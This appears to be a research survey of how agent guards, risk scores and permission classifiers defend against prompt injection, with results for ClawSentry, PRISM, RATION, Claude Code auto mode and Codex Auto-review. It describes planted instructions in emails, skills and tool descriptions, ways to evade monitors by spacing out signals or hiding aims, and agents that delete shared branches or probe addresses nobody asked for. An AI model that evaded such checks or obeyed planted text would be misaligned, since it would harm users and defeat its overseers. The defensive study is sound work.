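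The gateway consults these records before its ordinary checks. Fixed rules handle exact repeats and clear matches. If a match is uncertain, the action goes to the longer review. A language model can help recognise a repeated attempt, but it can only trigger a review, and the gateway makes the final decision.

This design treats a refusal as evidence that something may be wrong with the session, but responds narrowly. The agent keeps its shell tool and its other privileges, but faces stricter treatment when it returns to the same objective. This limits the effect on an honest agent that made one mistake, but a manipulated agent that moves on to a different harmful goal faces only the ordinary checks and whatever the refusal added to its risk score. Other systems respond more broadly, for example by requiring a person to step in after a certain number of refusals.

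### Results on SkillInject and SkillsSafety

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ClawSentry with five combinations of agent and model. SkillInject contains 180 obvious attacks and 139 "contextual" ones, which hide a malicious instruction in an otherwise legitimate task. SkillsSafety has 155 cases in six risk areas. Each cell shows the rate first without ClawSentry, then with it.

| Agent and model | SkillInject: contextual attack success | SkillInject: tasks completed | SkillsSafety: attack success | SkillsSafety: tasks completed |
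|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 39.55% → 2.61% | 83.78% → 83.05% | 44.5% → 12.50% | 38.7% → 25.66% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39.86% → 8.40% | 87.01% → 84.75% | 41.8% → 15.03% | 42.6% → 30.07% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 53.91% → 14.29% | 81.94% → 76.27% | 33.5% → 12.40% | 37.4% → 23.14% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 37.60% → 10.85% | 83.33% → 69.49% | 34.2% → 9.09% | 20.6% → 15.58% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 27.74% → 6.82% | 79.22% → 64.41% | 49.7% → 10.20% | 31.0% → 16.33% |

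The paper's summary includes the SkillInject result for GPT-5.4, which is the most favourable in the table. With that model, the success rate of contextual attacks fell to about a fifteenth of what it had been, while task completion barely changed. With MiniMax-2.7 and Kimi-K2.5, the same defence reduced task completion by about 14 and 15 percentage points, respectively. The success rate of obvious attacks fell from 19–35% to 4–6%.

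On SkillsSafety, attacks still succeeded 9% to 15% of the time, and every agent completed fewer tasks. The comparison with unprotected agents is also only approximate, because the researchers used the benchmark's published results for those agents instead of rerunning them. They also excluded protected runs that failed for technical reasons, which left 121 of the 155 cases for Claude Code with GLM-5.1.

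ClawSentry caused only part of the lost work. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 on 60 SkillsSafety cases, the agent completed 50.0% of tasks with a clean skill of the same kind and 31.7% with the poisoned skill and no defence. Adding ClawSentry lowered the second figure to 25.0%, or four fewer tasks. Part of that drop comes from the test procedure, which treated every deferral as a block because nobody was available to answer.

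The agent completed 43.3% of the same tasks with no skill. The researchers explain that blocking an action can't restore this performance, because by then the poisoned skill has already shaped the agent's plan. That seems a good reason to restart the session without the skill, at least when little work would be lost.

When neither the task nor the skill was malicious, ClawSentry rarely kept agents from completing the task. Four of the agent and model combinations completed all 58 harmless tasks without it and 98.7% of them with it. These tasks were evidently easy for the agents, so the result doesn't rule out larger drops in completion on long or unusual work.

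### How much the denial record contributes

Wang, Wei and colleagues also switched off individual parts of ClawSentry on a 60-case sample of SkillsSafety, again with Codex and GPT-5.4.

| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full ClawSentry | 12.73% | 25.45% |
| Without the record of denied effects | 19.30% | 29.82% |
| Without the review of new skills | 23.73% | 30.51% |

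Removing the denial record raised attack success by 6.57 percentage points, which, given the number of usable runs, corresponds to an increase from 7 successful attacks in 55 runs to 11 in 57. A difference of four attacks could easily be chance, so the test suggests that the record helps but can't show by how much. The agent also completed slightly more tasks without the record.

The choice of response made a larger difference. With Claude Code and MiniMax-M3, attacks succeeded 8.47% of the time when a suspicious skill was blocked. Allowing the skill but adding a warning to its documentation raised that rate to 24.56%, while task completion rose by only 2.4 percentage points. A safety note delivered while the agent was working did almost as well as blocking, at 10.53%. The researchers argue that warnings are weak because they compete with instructions the agent has already read.

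ClawSentry doesn't need a model to review most actions. Across 300 runs with five different reviewing models, the gateway processed 8,310 events and made 1,150 requests for model review, or 13.8 per 100 events. Only 114 of these were for the longer review. These counts exclude 689 reviews of new skills, some of which also used a model. If all of them had, the rate would be about 22 per 100 events. Attack success ranged from 11% to 17% depending on the reviewing model, so the protection doesn't rely on one particular model.

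Neither benchmark includes attacks designed specifically against ClawSentry. This matters especially for the denial record, which is meant to stop persistent attempts, because an attacker who knows about it has a reason to make each new attempt look unrelated to the last. The gateway limits the damage a deceived reviewer can do by not letting it change files, run commands or use the network, but the reviewer could still approve a harmful action.

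## OpenClaw PRISM: removing tools as a risk score rises

ClawSentry uses its risk score mainly to decide how closely to review an action. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a system that removes an agent's privileges as a risk score rises. PRISM is a security layer for OpenClaw, agent software in which a central program called the gateway handles the user's messages, the prompts to the model, the tool calls and the replies. The agent works normally after one weak sign of manipulation. As more signs arrive, PRISM warns the model, then blocks its high-risk tools, and finally stops it from starting sub-agents, which take over part of the task.

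PRISM adds up weak signs because some attacks never look clearly malicious at any one point. An attacker might spread an instruction over several messages or web pages, each of which would pass a filter. Li argues that such a pattern should eventually narrow what the agent can do, even though no single sign justifies a refusal.

### Which events add risk

PRISM runs its own code at ten points in the gateway's cycle. It scans each incoming message, the prompt before the gateway sends it to the model, and the results of tools that the operator has selected. Suspicious text in any of these raises the risk score. A scanner failure also raises it, because unchecked text might be malicious. Unlike some of the systems below, PRISM does not appear to count a refused tool call as a sign of manipulation.

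PRISM starts scanning with a fast check. It converts variant characters to a standard form, decodes some encoded text and removes zero-width characters, which attackers use to break up suspicious words. It then looks for weighted patterns, such as phrases that override earlier instructions, requests for passwords or the system prompt, and commands that misuse tools.

If a tool result looks suspicious, PRISM sends it to a separate scanner, which repeats the pattern check. If the pattern score is very high, the scanner immediately returns "malicious". Otherwise, it can use a small language model on the same machine to assess the result, and it combines that assessment with the pattern score into a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. If the model doesn't respond in time, the scanner uses the pattern score alone.

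The shortcut for high scores causes false alarms. Security training material that quotes an attack can match so many patterns that the scanner flags it without consulting the language model, which might have recognised the quotation. In one test, Li supplied prepared verdicts in place of the model's, and the scanner classified 26 of 30 texts correctly. The other four were harmless texts whose pattern scores had triggered the shortcut.

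### Two scores and three thresholds

PRISM keeps separate risk scores for the conversation, which covers messages to and from people, and the session, which covers prompts and tool results. This prevents unrelated sessions from sharing risk just because they use the same chat channel. A high conversation score can block outgoing messages. The session score controls tools and sub-agents, and PRISM clears it when the session ends.

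Each risk entry has a limited lifetime, and PRISM regularly deletes those that have expired. Li gives no formula, but a simple score with these properties is

$$R(t) = \sum_{i:\; t - t_i < L} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for signal $i$, $t_i$ is the time it arrived and $L$ is the lifetime of an entry. The score is the sum of all signals that haven't expired yet.

At the lowest threshold, PRISM adds a notice to the prompt that tells the model not to obey instructions in fetched content or tool results. At a higher threshold, it blocks high-risk tools, and at the highest it also blocks new sub-agents. Li publishes no values for the thresholds, the points or the lifetime.

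The order of the last two steps leaves a possible gap. Between the second and third thresholds, an agent that has lost its high-risk tools can still start a sub-agent. Li doesn't specify whether the sub-agent inherits the score. If the sub-agent's score starts from zero, it may have the tools its parent lost.

Expiry is necessary because false alarms also add up. Suppose harmless text sets off two false alarms an hour, worth 15 points each. Without expiry, the score would reach 240 by the end of an eight-hour session. If each entry lasted half an hour, the score would average 15. However, expiry also lets an attacker stay below a threshold by spacing the signals out.

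### The email example with a rising score

In the earlier example, the user asks the agent to summarize a project's emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction. Suppose the thresholds are 20, 40 and 60 points, each entry lasts 30 minutes, and the operator has listed email sending as a high-risk tool. These values and the scores in the table are illustrative.

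| Time | Event | Points | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The user makes the request | 0 | 0 | The agent has all its tools |
| 10:01 | The mailbox search returns the attacker's email, and the scanner finds it suspicious | +15 | 15 | None |
| 10:04 | The agent opens a linked web page with a similar instruction | +15 | 30 | PRISM adds the warning to the next prompt |
| 10:06 | A second page matches some patterns, and the scanner times out | +10 | 40 | PRISM blocks high-risk tools |
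| 10:07 | The agent tries to email the attacker | 0 | 40 | PRISM refuses |
| 10:08 | The agent tries to email the manager | 0 | 40 | PRISM refuses this too |
| 10:32 | The first entry has expired | −15 | 25 | The agent can send email again, and the warning remains |

Under the basic planner in FIDES, the agent would have lost its sending tool at 10:01, when the first outside email entered its context. PRISM lets it keep the tool for another five minutes. In a session with fewer suspicious texts, the manager would have received the summary without interruption. But an agent that obeyed the attacker's email at 10:02 could have sent the message.

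Restoring the tool at 10:32 is hard to justify on security grounds, because nothing since 10:08 suggests that the agent is no longer under the attacker's influence. PRISM redacts suspicious passages from tool results before storing them, so it may have removed the instruction. But if it missed the instruction, the attacker's text is still in the context when the agent gets its sending tool back. A FIDES label wouldn't expire, because it records what the context contains rather than how recently something looked suspicious.

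### The pilot evaluation

Li tested PRISM on 110 hand-written cases, 60 of them attacks. The test code fed scripted steps to PRISM's components and checked whether they blocked the right steps. No agent was working on a task, so Li could measure false alarms but not task completion.

The main comparison uses 80 of the cases (44 attacks and 36 harmless ones), and the scanner uses a small local model, Qwen3 8B. The "plugin" is the part of PRISM that runs inside the gateway and keeps the risk scores.

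| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Pattern check only | 18 (40.9%) | 8 (22.2%) |
| Plugin without the scanner | 20 (45.5%) | 7 (19.4%) |
| Plugin with the scanner | 24 (54.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| Full PRISM | 42 (95.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |

The increase from 54.5% to 95.5% came with a separate, fixed policy layer that checks who is calling a tool, whether the policy allows that tool and whether a shell command is dangerous. The full system blocked 18 more attacks than the plugin with the scanner, and the published totals show that these were the 18 cases written to test the policy layer. The layer can refuse these cases, which include calls from unauthorised users and attempts to use forbidden tools, without a risk score.

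In the other 47 cases, which test the plugin over a sequence of steps, PRISM with the scanner blocked 24 of 26 attacks and 5 of 21 harmless cases, a false alarm rate of 24%. The overall false alarm rate is lower because it includes 15 harmless calls that the policy explicitly allowed.

PRISM could block some attacks in these 47 cases only after a scanner verdict had raised the session's risk score, so the score does affect what PRISM blocks. The published figures don't show that adding up several signals works better than acting on one. Li planned to test this by having PRISM judge each message independently, but did not report a result.

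The scanner also slows the agent down. The plugin alone processed 95% of cases in less than a thousandth of a second each, but with the scanner, the slowest 5% took at least 12.5 seconds each, nearly all of it spent running the local model.

### Adding signals up or averaging them

A score can also be a moving average. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, present a guard for groups of cooperating agents that gives each agent a threat score between 0 and 1. After each message or action, the guard updates the score with

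$$\tau_{t+1} = \alpha\,\tau_t + (1-\alpha)\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the risk of the latest event and $\alpha$ determines how slowly the score forgets earlier ones. This is an exponential average. The influence of an event shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ with every later event, however much time passes between them. A busy agent could forget an attack within a minute, while in PRISM the entry would last just as long for a busy agent as for an idle one.

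The two formulas also treat repeated weak signals differently. If every event has a risk of 0.3, the average approaches 0.3 and never exceeds it, while a sum with expiry keeps growing as long as new signals arrive faster than old ones expire. An average is therefore suitable for measuring how suspicious an agent's recent behaviour has been overall, but it can't catch an attack made up of many weak signals, which PRISM's score is meant to detect.

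In the experiments, Yang and colleagues used a simpler rule. A language model read the latest event and raised the threat level, a whole number from 0 to 4, by one if the event was suspicious, lowered it by one if the event was clearly safe, and otherwise left it unchanged. Unlike the published formula, this rule lets weak signals add up, since four slightly suspicious events in a row take an agent from level 0 to level 4.

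When the level rises, QuadSentinel checks more safety conditions and judges possible violations more strictly, but it doesn't take tools away. A low level makes it more likely to allow an action. In one example, a user asks for a summary of information about dark net markets, and the guard flags the agent for illegal activity because of the keywords. The component that makes the final decision still allows the search, because the agent has behaved well so far and is only searching the web.

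Yang and colleagues tested their guard with and without the threat score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Without the score, the false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 9.1%, and the share of unsafe cases the guard caught fell from 85.2% to 81.8%. This is better evidence for keeping a score than PRISM's pilot, and the main benefit was fewer interruptions of harmless work. But removing the score also removed a language model's assessment of the latest event, so memory of earlier events may account for only part of the difference. In addition, AgentHarm's harmful requests come from the user, not from text planted in an email or web page.

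### A weighted sum of conversation signals

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, apply a risk score to conversations with chatbots. They call the problem conversational risk accumulation. A user might, for example, split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, or collect details about a person that together reveal where that person lives. The score after turn $t$ combines three signals, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

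$$\mathrm{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde S_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde S_3(t)$$

The drift signal $\tilde S_1$ measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. $S_2$ measures how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and $\tilde S_3$ rises as the chatbot refuses less often. The default warning threshold is 0.45. The proposed responses start with a warning and a question about the user's intent, then escalate to extra confirmations and a more cautious model, and finally to ending the conversation.

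The score behaved as intended in simulations, which used 30-turn sequences of signal values that the researchers constructed by hand. It stayed below 0.09 for the harmless sequence and reached 0.51 for one that imitated a question split across turns. The sequences contain no actual conversation, so they only illustrate the formula.

The score did poorly on written dialogues. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 240 eight-turn conversations they had generated from templates, half of them harmful and half harmless but on matching topics. A harmful conversation scored higher than a harmless one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the score also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

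One cause was the measure of sensitive information. In one category, the harmless conversations were about public figures such as Marie Curie and mentioned many names and places. They often scored higher than conversations that pieced together a private person's profile.

A small neural network trained on the same signals and a few other features ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and flagged 0.8% of the harmless conversations. On text written by people, it ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly. That test used 750 attack conversations and 222 ordinary chats, but the attacks came from one collection and the chats from another, so the network may have picked up on differences unrelated to risk. Qwen3Guard, a general safety model that reads the whole transcript, reached 99.7% on the same test.

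These results come from chat conversations, none of which involved an agent losing tools, but they suggest that a plausible sum with hand-chosen weights can perform little better than chance. They also show that a system can consider a session's history without keeping a running score, by having a model reread the transcript. Rereading takes more time and computing power, and if an agent is under attack, the transcript would include the attacker's text.

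### Counting requests and refusals

The Agent Control Protocol is an admission-control scheme, meaning that it decides whether to admit each of an agent's requests before anything happens. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, defines a risk score from 0 to 100 that the scheme calculates anew for every request:

$$RS = \min(100,\; B + F_{\text{res}} + F_{\text{ctx}} + F_{\text{hist}} + F_{\text{anom}})$$

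$B$ depends on the kind of action, with 0 for reading and 35 for a payment. $F_{\text{res}}$ adds up to 45 points for a restricted resource. $F_{\text{ctx}}$ covers circumstances such as a request outside working hours, and $F_{\text{hist}}$ covers the agent's record over the past day. In the current version, the last term is

$$F_{\text{anom}} = 20\,[n_{60\,\text{s}} > 10] + 15\,[d_{24\,\text{h}} \ge 3] + 15\,[n_{5\,\text{min}} \ge 3]$$

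where a bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, $n$ counts the agent's requests for the same action on the same resource in the given period, and $d$ counts its refused requests. At the standard setting, the scheme approves a request that scores up to 39, sends one that scores 40 to 69 to a person, and refuses anything higher. After three refusals within ten minutes, a cooldown begins, during which it refuses everything the agent requests.

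Fernandez tested the formula on 500 identical transfer requests, each with a base score of 35. A version without memory approved all of them. The full scheme approved 2, sent 8 to a person and refused 3. Those refusals started the cooldown, and the scheme then refused the other 487. The test was synthetic, with every request made at the same simulated moment. It confirms that the code follows the formula, but nothing in the test distinguishes an attack from legitimate repetition. A payroll agent that paid 500 employees from one account could set off the same cooldown.

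A second synthetic test exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which counted all of an agent's requests together. Eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of a later, unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, so the scheme refused the transfer instead of sending it to a person. Fernandez fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of action and resource, though the cooldown still applies to everything the agent does. PRISM separates conversations and sessions for a similar reason.

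Refusals continue to raise risk scores long after a cooldown ends. In a scripted simulation, an audit tool normally scored 60 and needed a person's approval. One refusal before an attack and two during it triggered a cooldown. After the cooldown expired, the three refusals still added 15 points. The audit tool's score rose to 75 and it was refused outright, while a weather lookup rose from 0 to 15 and remained available. For up to a day, the agent therefore kept its harmless tools but lost those that had been borderline before the attack. That seems more sensible than restoring every tool at once.

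Fernandez's only run with a real model was a five-turn session with DeepSeek-R1 8B. A weather report contained an instruction to transfer money to an attacker, and the model followed it twice. The scheme refused both transfers, but it would have done so without any memory, because the fixed part of the score for a payment from a restricted account is 35 + 45 = 80. The user then asked for a legitimate transfer of $50. The scheme refused that too, and this third refusal triggered a cooldown that removed all the agent's tools for five minutes.

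### RATION: thresholds that rise after each warning

A system can measure how much an agent does instead of looking for signs of manipulation. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Perplexity and Purdue University that compares an agent's activity with earlier runs of similar tasks. In the paper's example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission to do this, so a check on each call would find nothing wrong, but the repeated restarts keep the service offline.

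Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits it contains, such as a named recipient or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category, which has a list of tools used in earlier runs. Ordinary code then blocks any call that violates these limits or uses a tool outside the list.

Each category also has thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of earlier runs without attacks. If a call would exceed one, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so after $m$ such interventions the threshold is

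$$\theta_m = 1.5^m\,\theta_0$$

RATION becomes more permissive after each intervention, which is the reverse of PRISM's approach. This is meant to avoid repeatedly interrupting a long but legitimate task, but an agent can ignore the reminders and continue. With an initial threshold of 4 calls that change something, an agent that made 100 such calls would receive eight reminders for those calls and no firm refusal.

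Du and colleagues tested real models in simulated environments, adding the controls one at a time. They used AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to change its plan, and the telecom part of DTap, a larger benchmark of simulated workplaces. They measured task completion in runs without attacks.

| Controls in force | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | DTap telecom: attack success | DTap telecom: tasks completed |
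|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% | 42.3% | 75.5% |
| The user's limits on single calls | 22.4% | 65.0% | 17.2% | 71.8% |
| Plus the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 65.0% | 14.7% | 71.8% |
| Plus the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 70.0% | 6.4% | 70.0% |
| Plus the activity thresholds | 1.4% | 63.3% | 6.4% | 72.7% |

Most of the protection comes from rules that block a call. On AgentDyn, limits on totals, such as "at most three emails", cut attack success by more than half without reducing the number of completed tasks. This is good evidence for counting across a session, though it applies to limits that the user set in advance. The activity thresholds, which are closer to a risk score, helped on AgentDyn but made no difference to attack success on DTap. The drop in completed tasks on AgentDyn was 4 of 60, which could be chance.

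Across all of DTap, RATION reduced attack success from 38.7% to 16.5%, while task completion without attacks barely changed, from 80.7% to 80.4%. On AgentDyn, it completed 63.3% of tasks. The researchers also tested Progent, which completed 6.7%. But the earlier runs came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so they closely resembled the test tasks. A company whose agents take on new kinds of work may have no comparable history. In that case, RATION allows every tool and uses the highest thresholds from its other categories.

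Optimising attacks against RATION raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to between 12% and 16%. The optimised attacks mostly worked by tampering with tool descriptions, which the design assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

The limits can also restrain an agent that nobody is attacking. In one test, a web address the user had named returned a "not found" error. Unprotected agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses the user hadn't asked for, while agents under RATION never did.

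### When the first call does the damage

Removing a tool only after several signals have accumulated may be too late, because a single email can leak a contract and a single payment can empty an account. In the illustrative session above, the attacker's email added 15 points, well below the 40 that would have blocked the sending tool. An operator could make that signal worth 40 points, but then it would remove the tool on its own, even when it was a false alarm.

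The usual reply is that the score is a second layer over fixed rules. PRISM checks every tool call for forbidden commands, protected files and risky destinations, whatever the score, and searches outgoing messages for passwords and similar secrets. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenClaw itself also blocks high-risk tools such as shell commands and file deletion by default when a request comes through the gateway's web interface. In the email example, RATION could take the manager's address from the user's request and refuse the attacker's address on the first attempt.

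The reply is convincing where someone can write such a rule in advance. It also fits the results, since fixed rules accounted for most of the measured benefit in PRISM and RATION. The score is then needed for harm that builds up over many permitted steps, such as the repeated restarts. Acting after the third or fourth step can still prevent most of that harm.

It is less convincing when the right action depends on what the agent reads. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the project report to whoever requested it by email. The user's request contains no address, and Du and colleagues deliberately set no limits on values the agent discovers during the task. An attacker who writes "please send me the report" needs the agent to make only one call, to a permitted tool, and a pattern check would find nothing suspicious in the message. The risk score would probably still be zero when the report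 went out.

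## Claude Code auto mode: returning decisions to a person after repeated blocks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a permission setting called auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, judges risky actions before they run. The classifier can refuse a harmful first call, which a risk score based on evidence from earlier calls can't stop. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent can no longer act without a person's approval.

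Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless the user or their company has chosen otherwise.

### How the classifier judges an action

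Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files in the project folder, where the user can check the changes afterwards. Fixed rules written by the user or their company settle other actions. The classifier handles the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

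Auto mode checks each action in two stages. First, a model answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reads the same input again and reasons before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own comments. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a manipulated agent can't justify its actions to the classifier. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere, so it should refuse. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the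 agent cancels a job called `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from.

The classifier applies the user's permission narrowly. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In auto mode, such a request doesn't authorize the deletion. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. A few "hard deny" rules, such as the ban on sending secrets to outside parties, apply even when the user explicitly asks for the action. In those cases, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

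A user can also set limits in conversation, for instance by writing "don't push", and the classifier then blocks matching actions. Because the classifier finds the limit by rereading the transcript, the limit may be lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation therefore recommends a fixed rule where the user needs a firm guarantee.

### A warning for suspected injections

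A separate detector scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them. If it finds one, it adds a warning to the agent's context to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent still reads the text and keeps all its tools. The warning also doesn't appear to count towards the limits of three or twenty blocks, because those cover actions the classifier has refused.

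This warning is a weaker response than removing tools, which the basic planner in FIDES does as soon as any untrusted text arrives, but a false alarm does almost no harm. In ClawSentry's tests, a safety note delivered during the work protected much better than a warning in a skill's documentation. Auto mode's warning is closer to the safety note because it arrives with the suspicious text. If the agent follows the injection anyway, only the fixed rules and the classifier can stop the resulting action.

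### Three blocks in a row or twenty in total

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and a reason instead of the tool's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". After a single false alarm, the agent usually retries once and the session continues.

Auto mode pauses when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these thresholds. The total count lasts the whole session and resets only when it reaches twenty and triggers a pause. The consecutive count presumably resets whenever the classifier allows an action.

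Suppose the agent needs to copy a report to a company storage folder that the classifier doesn't recognise, and the classifier blocks three attempts in a row. The user then gets a permission prompt. If the user approves the copy, it runs and auto mode resumes, so approving one action also lets the agent take others without asking again. Approval has a narrower effect here than endorsing an email does in PRUDENTIA, because the classifier still checks later actions.

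Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and even before a threshold is reached, the user can approve one so that the agent may retry it. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code has refused such approvals since 30 October if the user can't read the whole call on the screen.

If nobody is there to answer the prompt in an interactive session, the agent waits, and the risky action doesn't run until someone returns. Developers can also start Claude Code from a script, with no way to show a prompt. Claude Code originally terminated such a run when it reached a threshold. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so the thresholds no longer add any restriction beyond the classifier's own blocks. The agent can keep trying, and the classifier may mistakenly allow one of the attempts. To limit this risk, Anthropic now starts scripted runs in manual mode unless the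 developer chooses otherwise. In that mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs an approval it can't get.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works inside OpenAI. Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses its commands can reach. A separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

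OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation gives the rule for repeated denials. A turn here means the agent's work on one message from the user.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the model reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the reviewing model receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | A transcript that also includes tool results and the agent's comments |
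| Threshold | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in the session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of the turn |
| Response at the threshold | Claude Code asks a person for approval | Codex aborts the turn |
| Effect of a person's approval | The action runs and auto mode resumes | Codex may retry that exact action once, and the reviewer checks it again |

Codex's second threshold measures how often the reviewer has refused recently, while Claude Code's total keeps growing over a long session even if blocks are rare. Codex's reviewer has more information than Anthropic's classifier, but an attacker may have written some of it. In red-teaming (tests in which people or models try to defeat a defence), OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be tricked into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its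 aims, because its requests may look harmless.

### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the measurements of auto mode in this part of the story, and it sells the product. At launch, it reported these rates for a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
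| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project.

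Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the user would otherwise do.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

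### How often people catch a dangerous command

People approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests when auto mode launched and 97% in August. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

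To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without putting anything at risk. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

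The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having them check its approvals would have added almost nothing. Testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same.

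The study's design is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the 13.6% may not hold in real work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were being paid to finish a task. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, so the study compares only how often they allowed harmful ones.

Independent research supports the finding that approval requests get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said the same. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers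 adjusted for how much each person used agents.

Approval prompts can themselves make user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set up automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

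### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm from actions the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

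Unlike those in the tester study, these sessions involved real work, but users chose the mode themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure so he can verify each call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for severe harm, and the gap would overstate auto mode's advantage. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for ordinary use.

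### The 720 injection attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test current versions of Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection in July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data.

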